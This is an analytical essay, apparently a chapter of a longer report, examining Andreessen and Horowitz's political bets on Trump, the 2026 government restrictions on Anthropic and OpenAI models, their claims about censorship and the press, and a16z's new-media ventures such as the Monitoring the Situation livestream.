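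Chapman and Allison reported that by July 2024 a16z had given $44 million to Fairshake, a super PAC that backs candidates of either party based on their position on crypto. That is almost ten times what Andreessen is known to have given to pro-Trump groups, and it is how a one-issue voter would spend. The hosts already had access to Biden's senior officials and disliked what they heard from them.

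Horowitz then complicated both accounts. Biden left the race five days after the episode, and on 4 October Horowitz told staff by email that he and his wife Felicia planned a "significant" donation to the new Democratic candidate, Vice President Kamala Harris, as Axios' *Scoop* (2024) first reported. *Ben Horowitz will donate to Harris campaign after Trump support* (Carson and McBride, 2024) describes the donation as a personal gift made out of friendship. Horowitz confirmed the plan by publishing the email, which still called the Biden-Harris administration "exceptionally destructive on tech policy", according to Fox Business' *Tech venture capitalist to donate to Harris after supporting Trump*. A strict one-issue voter would not have given money to a member of that administration. Personal ties evidently mattered to Horowitz, as Masnick says, but they led him to support Harris as well as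 Trump.

The hosts returned to the subject a week after the election in *Trump is About to Change Everything For Tech Startups* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024). The episode notes list the importance of bipartisan support and "the rightful role of regulation" among the topics. This fits Horowitz's view in July that AI regulation should wait for real problems.

Whatever their motives, Andreessen and Horowitz gained access to the new administration. According to Fortune (2024), by December 2024 Andreessen was helping it form policy and interview officials, and had spent about half his time since the election at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) describes the firm as a key adviser to the White House on AI.

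### What Trump delivered

In the first year of Trump's term, the hosts got most of what they wanted. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office. He signed a replacement that week to speed up AI development. In February 2025 the SEC dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase, in which a16z was an early investor. That July Trump signed a law on stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. In an October interview with Garfinkle (2025), *Ben Horowitz and Raghu Raghuram on AI, politics, and the questions*, Horowitz credited the administration with clearer crypto rules and the AI order.

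The proposed tax on unrealised gains was not enacted. *How the Trump administration is giving even more tax breaks*, a New York Times report published in the Star Tribune, reports that the Treasury went further by weakening a 2022 minimum tax on large corporations and giving tax breaks to crypto companies and private equity firms.

AI policy changed direction in 2026. The Information traces the change to powerful new models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which worried bank executives and intelligence agencies. In May the White House circulated a draft order that asked developers to submit certain models for review at least 90 days before release. Trump postponed it after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks objected, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Zuckerberg and Sacks played leading roles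 in the lobbying. On 2 June Trump signed a milder order that set up voluntary testing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, the version it had released to the public with safeguards. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The order arrived in a letter at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg, which called the order unprecedented in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

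In late June the White House turned to OpenAI next, asking it to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI confirmed the request in a statement that MLex's *OpenAI announces 'limited preview' of GPT-5.6 at White House's request* (2026) reproduces.

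Both restrictions ended quickly. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The limits on GPT-5.6 ended in early July, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had never needed permission. The administration then settled on a voluntary system that lets developers submit models up to 30 days before release. Techdirt reports that the government tests these models against classified criteria and that the system will reportedly leave out open models. It also reports that some critics expect the secrecy to favour large companies.

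This is worse, by the hosts' own standard, than what they had campaigned against. Biden's order made a few developers report on their models, while Trump's government took Fable away from all its customers within hours, including the startups that had built on it.

Sacks, who had recently left the White House, defended the order. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026) quotes his argument that if Fable's safeguards failed, people who should not have Mythos's hacking abilities would get them. The hosts could use the same defence, since Horowitz had never ruled out acting on real problems. But Anthropic said officials had shown it only a narrow way around the safeguards, which turned up minor flaws that other public models could also find. If Anthropic is right, the government acted on a danger it expected. In July 2024, Horowitz had blamed Europe's lack of innovation on its habit of doing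 the same.

A better defence of the hosts is that an endorsement is a choice between candidates, and a Harris administration might have reacted to Mythos in the same way or gone further, though nobody can check that. Trump did roughly what they hoped on crypto and tax. On AI, he delivered the repeal he had promised, but not the hands-off government they had inferred from it.

### Whether the hosts stayed silent

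Masnick exaggerated when he wrote on 29 June 2026 that the hosts' response was "crickets". Andreessen had posted his satirical piece on AI regulation that month, and *Tech World Reacts to Trump Controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos* (2026) lists him among those who commented on the order. In July Horowitz spoke publicly against restricting open models.

Masnick's underlying complaint is better supported. He wanted to know whether the hosts would admit they had been wrong about Trump, and neither appears to have done so. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* made a similar criticism of Trump's supporters in the industry, starting with Andreessen. On 16 July 2026, exactly two years after the endorsement, the hosts' firm reissued a 2025 conversation in which they and Sacks discussed Trump's AI and crypto policies. The new introduction in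 *Replay 2025* (Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues, 2026) promotes "permissionless innovation" and does not mention the June order.

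## Free speech, censorship and the press

When the hosts talk about censorship, they tend to mix three claims that need different evidence: that governments and social media companies suppressed lawful speech, that AI developers may build censorship into their models, and that the established press lost the public's trust and turned on technology companies.

### Pressure on social media companies

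Andreessen gave his version of this history in a16z's *Ben & Marc* (2026), the main feed's release of the January episode with Packy McCormick. He says three reporters cornered him at a party his firm gave for journalists soon after The New Yorker profiled him in 2015. They were furious that Facebook, whose board he sat on, wasn't censoring enough political content, and wanted him to make Mark Zuckerberg do more. He says the press and the government could control speech from 2017 to 2025, but he believes "those wars are just simply over" in the United States.

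The First Amendment, which Andreessen says he cited to the reporters, restricts the government. It doesn't stop a reporter from asking Facebook to remove a lawful post, or Facebook from removing it. The legal question is whether officials forced the companies to act.

Government officials did press social media companies to remove posts. In August 2024 Zuckerberg told Congress that the Biden administration had "repeatedly pressured" Meta for months to remove posts about COVID-19, including jokes, though he said the final decisions were Meta's. A federal appeals court found in 2023 that some officials had probably coerced the companies. The Supreme Court threw the case out the next year because the people suing couldn't link their own harm to the pressure, without ruling on whether the pressure was lawful.

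Andreessen's dates are harder to defend. His period of control includes almost all of Trump's first term, when Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop. It also ends too early. In September 2025 ABC suspended the comedian Jimmy Kimmel hours after the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters over his show. Kimmel was back within a week, which fits Andreessen's view that Americans won't tolerate a return to the old days. But Andreessen also says technology companies no longer remove lawful speech at the government's request, and two weeks after Kimmel's suspension Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, because the Justice Department asked it to.

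### Censorship by AI models

The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* quotes Andreessen calling AI censorship "a million times more dangerous" than censorship on social media. The number is rhetoric, but the worry behind it is reasonable. People may find a post elsewhere if a social network hides it, but if children learn from an AI model and banks use it to assess loans, its developer's opinions could affect many decisions without anyone noticing.

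China's 2023 rules already require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot avoids questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. The best-known American case was a company's own mistake. In February 2024, Google's image generator drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers, and Google stopped it from generating pictures of people. The US government came closer to policing a model's politics in July 2025, when Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only ideologically neutral models. The order applies only to government purchases, but it lets officials decide which models count as neutral.

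Open-weight models are a good way to counter this kind of control. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions about Tiananmen and published the result. It could do this only because DeepSeek had released the weights.

The hosts' November 2024 episode on AI policy also dealt with censorship. The show's summary mentions "growing internal conflicts within the AI safety community" on the subject but doesn't name anyone involved. The conflict is probably between people who fear catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, and people who worry more about hate speech and misinformation. The first group wants a model to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, while the second may also want it to avoid certain opinions.

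Limits on weapons instructions differ from limits on political opinion, because a person can express any political view in full without a recipe for nerve gas. American courts have made a similar distinction. In 1997 an appeals court let victims' relatives sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, though a book that only defended murder would have been protected speech.

Andreessen replies that one limit leads to the other. In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he accepted that every platform must restrict some material, such as child abuse images, but argued that governments and activists would then always demand more. The pandemic supports his argument, since officials who set out to stop dangerous medical claims ended up complaining about jokes. Developers also use much the same training to make a model refuse either kind of request, so the public can't easily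 tell what a company has done in the name of safety. That is a good reason to make companies publish what their models refuse, but a poor reason to have no limits.

### The break with the press

The hosts give their fullest account of the press in the July 2025 episode *New Media* (Horowitz, Andreessen and Torenberg, 2025). They begin with how the internet broke up a media system that a few large outlets had controlled. They date a "structural break" between technology and the press to 2017, and discuss whether journalists had given up objectivity for activism. In January, Andreessen went further and called the press of those years an "extreme and negative monoculture".

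Journalists had other reasons to become more critical. In 2017 an engineer's account of sexual harassment at Uber set off a crisis there, and Facebook admitted selling political advertisements to a Russian influence operation. Technology companies had also become powerful, which drew scrutiny from reporters. Journalists also had a grievance, because American newspapers' advertising revenue had fallen from about $49 billion in 2005 to about $16 billion in 2017, and much of the money had gone to Google and Facebook.

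Public trust in the press has fallen, but not on the hosts' timeline. Gallup's surveys found that 72% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media in 1976, 53% in 1997 and 32% in 2016. Trust then rose to 45% by 2018, mainly because Democrats became more confident in the press under Trump. By September 2025 it had dropped to 28%, the lowest on record, with 51% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans expressing trust. Most of the decline therefore came before 2017, though that may be when technology executives fell out with reporters.

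The hosts draw on Martin Gurri, a former CIA media analyst who wrote *The Revolt of the Public*, to explain the wider decline. Chicago Booth's *How the Elites Are Losing Control* summarises his argument that large institutions kept their authority partly by controlling information, and lost the public's trust when the internet ended that control. The revolt that follows can be nihilistic, since people may agree on what they reject without agreeing on a replacement. Gurri discussed this crisis of authority with Wiblin and Harris (2019) in *Martin Gurri on the revolt of the public & crisis of authority*, six years before the hosts' episode.

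Horowitz and colleagues describe social media as both "an x-ray and an engine". An x-ray exposes failures that institutions had always hidden, in which case they would deserve the distrust, while an engine produces distrust even of institutions that are doing their jobs. Gurri's account allows for both, but it doesn't explain why trust had already fallen by 19 points between 1976 and 1997, when few Americans were online, or why Democrats and Republicans with the same internet now differ by 43 points.

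### Who sets the agenda

The hosts also claim that podcasters have replaced pundits in setting the agenda. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* supports part of this claim. In the United States, 54% of people got news from social media and video sites in a given week, compared with 50% from television and 48% from news websites. In the week after Trump's inauguration, 22% came across Joe Rogan discussing the news.

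But only 15% had listened to a news podcast in the previous week, about as many as had read a printed newspaper or magazine. Most podcasts also have smaller audiences than Rogan's. The hosts' own episode, a16z's *Marc & Ben on the Collapse of Traditional Media* (2025), had about 23,500 views on YouTube when the site Glasp copied it.

By February 2026 Andreessen was giving viral posts the main role instead. In the talk that Andreessen Horowitz released that month, he said a viral post takes off within about 12 hours and is forgotten within 36, so newspapers and television cover yesterday's posts. That is often true, but reporters also start many of the stories that people post about. In March 2025, for example, The Atlantic revealed that officials had accidentally added its editor to a group chat about air strikes on Yemen, and the story dominated social media for days.

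### Going direct

The July episode ends with advice for founders to use short clips to get attention, long conversations to explain themselves, and their own channels to speak to the public. The hosts call the mix of clips and conversations a barbell, because nearly all of a barbell's weight is at its two ends.

In the February talk, Horowitz explained why his firm had come to distrust the press. When the firm was new, a newspaper obtained its investment results and judged a roughly year-old fund a failure. Venture funds rarely have much to show after a year, but he felt the firm had no way to correct the story. Now, he said, he and Andreessen could go on 30 podcasts, talk about something more interesting and "erase that from everybody's memory very quickly".

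Changing the subject is a good defence against a mistaken story, but it works just as well against a true one, such as a report that a founder's product has hurt someone.

Horowitz also advised Andreessen to make controversial points in a podcast instead of on Twitter, because most scandals come from remarks without context. The advice is sensible, but cutting episodes into short clips partly defeats it, since most people who see a clip won't watch the rest of the episode. a16z's *Why nerds are more clippable* calls long material cut into short clips "the essential atomic unit of media now". Andreessen's story about officials threatening to classify mathematics reached most of its audience through clips.

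### Substack and the firm's stakes

In a16z's January episode, the hosts present Substack, which lets writers sell newsletters directly to readers, as proof that a freer system works. Horowitz says readers' loyalty has moved from newspapers to individual writers. Andreessen had doubted that journalists would write differently if they left their employers, but Hamish McKenzie, a Substack co-founder, persuaded him that many wrote as they did because they had bills to pay.

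Andreessen calls this a supply-driven market, meaning that once writers can earn money, they produce new work, which attracts readers. Substack's five million paid subscriptions by March 2025 are good evidence that he was right. He also suggests that Substack could grow to a thousand times the size of the existing content industry, which is unrealistic. American newspapers alone take in about $20 billion a year, and a thousand times that would be around two-thirds of the US economy.

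The hosts also praise Substack for resisting pressure to censor. In December 2023, it refused to ban or demonetize newsletters that promoted Nazi views. The following month it removed five for inciting violence. It has also always banned pornography, though it has fewer limits on speech than most platforms.

Both men have a financial interest in the subject. Andreessen says a16z was Substack's original investor and is its largest outside investor. The firm also put $400 million into Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter, and Andreessen calls that purchase a "gigantic turning point" for free speech. To his credit, he declined to claim any "moral heroism" and said that Twitter and LinkedIn, in which he was an early investor, had both at times been part of the "censorship machine".

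### Who asks the hard questions

The main objection to going direct is that people who own their show seldom face hard questions on it. McCormick was a friendly guest in January. He had just published a long article about a16z, which Andreessen called "absolutely incredible" at the start, and he said he had worked with the firm's crypto team. When Andreessen finished his story about the angry reporters, McCormick asked what the new era would be like, not what they had wanted Facebook to remove. Nobody challenged the thousandfold claim about Substack either.

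Andreessen and Horowitz argue that length makes up for this. They say complicated subjects don't fit into sound bites, and a listener who hears someone explain their thinking for 90 minutes can judge it better than a reader who gets two sentences in a newspaper. The argument has some merit. Listeners can learn from a long conversation whether a speaker is thoughtful or consistent, but not what the speaker leaves out. The 85-minute endorsement episode, for example, didn't mention that Biden's proposed tax would have let founders with few liquid assets put off paying.

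a16z can bring in critics, as it did for *Balaji and Taylor Lorenz on AI and media*, which pairs the former a16z partner Balaji Srinivasan with Lorenz, a journalist who has often criticised the technology industry. A similar conversation on The Ben & Marc Show would have answered the objection better than another episode among friends.

### The New Media team

Andreessen Horowitz has turned these ideas into a service for the companies it invests in. In *What is New Media?*, Torenberg, Danco and colleagues (2025) said they wanted to build the best media operation in venture capital. They offered founders a "timeline takeover", a burst of videos, podcasts, essays and posts meant to dominate social media for a day. Some staff temporarily work inside a company to run its launch. A fellowship trains people the companies can hire. Torenberg said in the February talk that 2,000 people had applied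 for its first 65 places.

Torenberg and colleagues justify publishing every day with a calculation. They write that a team that publishes weekly and improves by 1% each time would be about 65% better after a year, while a team that publishes five times as often and improves by a fifth as much each time would be 165% better. Both teams would actually improve by about 68%.

In its June 2026 report on the team's first year, Andreessen Horowitz calls the work "go-direct as a service". The firm reports a million followers on X, a quarter of a million subscribers to its daily newsletter and 160,000 followers on Instagram. It also says launches have brought startups contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, but its evidence is mostly founders' testimonials, and it doesn't compare these startups with ones that launched without the team.

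The same report concedes that "the right story in the right publication can still matter a lot", and the team helps founders get press coverage. It also repeats a friend's description of new media as "insider media", made by and for people in the same circle. That is a sensible way to reach engineers and investors, but it is very different from the more open public debate promised in the July episode.

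In February 2026 Andreessen applied an idea from the fighter pilot John Boyd to the press. Boyd held that whoever observes, decides and acts fastest can leave an opponent permanently confused, and Andreessen thinks the internet has done this to newspapers. In June he and Horowitz told an audience at their firm's New Media Summit how founders can develop a public voice, according to Andreessen Horowitz.

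### Monitoring the Situation

The firm's most ambitious attempt to keep up with the internet is Monitoring the Situation (MTS), a round-the-clock livestream that began on X on 20 April 2026. Axios' *Silicon Valley is building its own news-industrial complex* (2026) describes it as part of a wave of technology money going into news. OpenAI bought TBPN, a popular technology talk show, the same month, according to The Peak's *Silicon Valley is building its own media ecosystem*.

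Torenberg and his colleague Brent Liang lead MTS, and McCormick is one of its individual backers, according to Particle's *a16z Backs ‘Monitoring the Situation,’ a 24/7 Livestream News Venture on X*. MTS's hosts react to posts on X, follow prediction markets and bring on guests for quick comments.

UnHerd (2026) reviewed the channel three days after its launch and found technical glitches, awkward pauses and rambling discussion. In one segment after Tim Cook left Apple, a host read out his Wikipedia entry. Three days is too soon to judge a new channel, but the reviewer's complaint about "little added interpretation or authority" applies to the format as well as the execution. Hosts who react to posts as they appear have little time to check them, and Andreessen himself says short posts spread because they provoke emotion.

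MTS also depends on X, so its makers rely on a platform that Musk controls instead of on newspaper editors. In April 2023, Musk's Twitter stopped users from liking or retweeting posts that linked to Substack, after Substack announced a competing feature. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in both companies.
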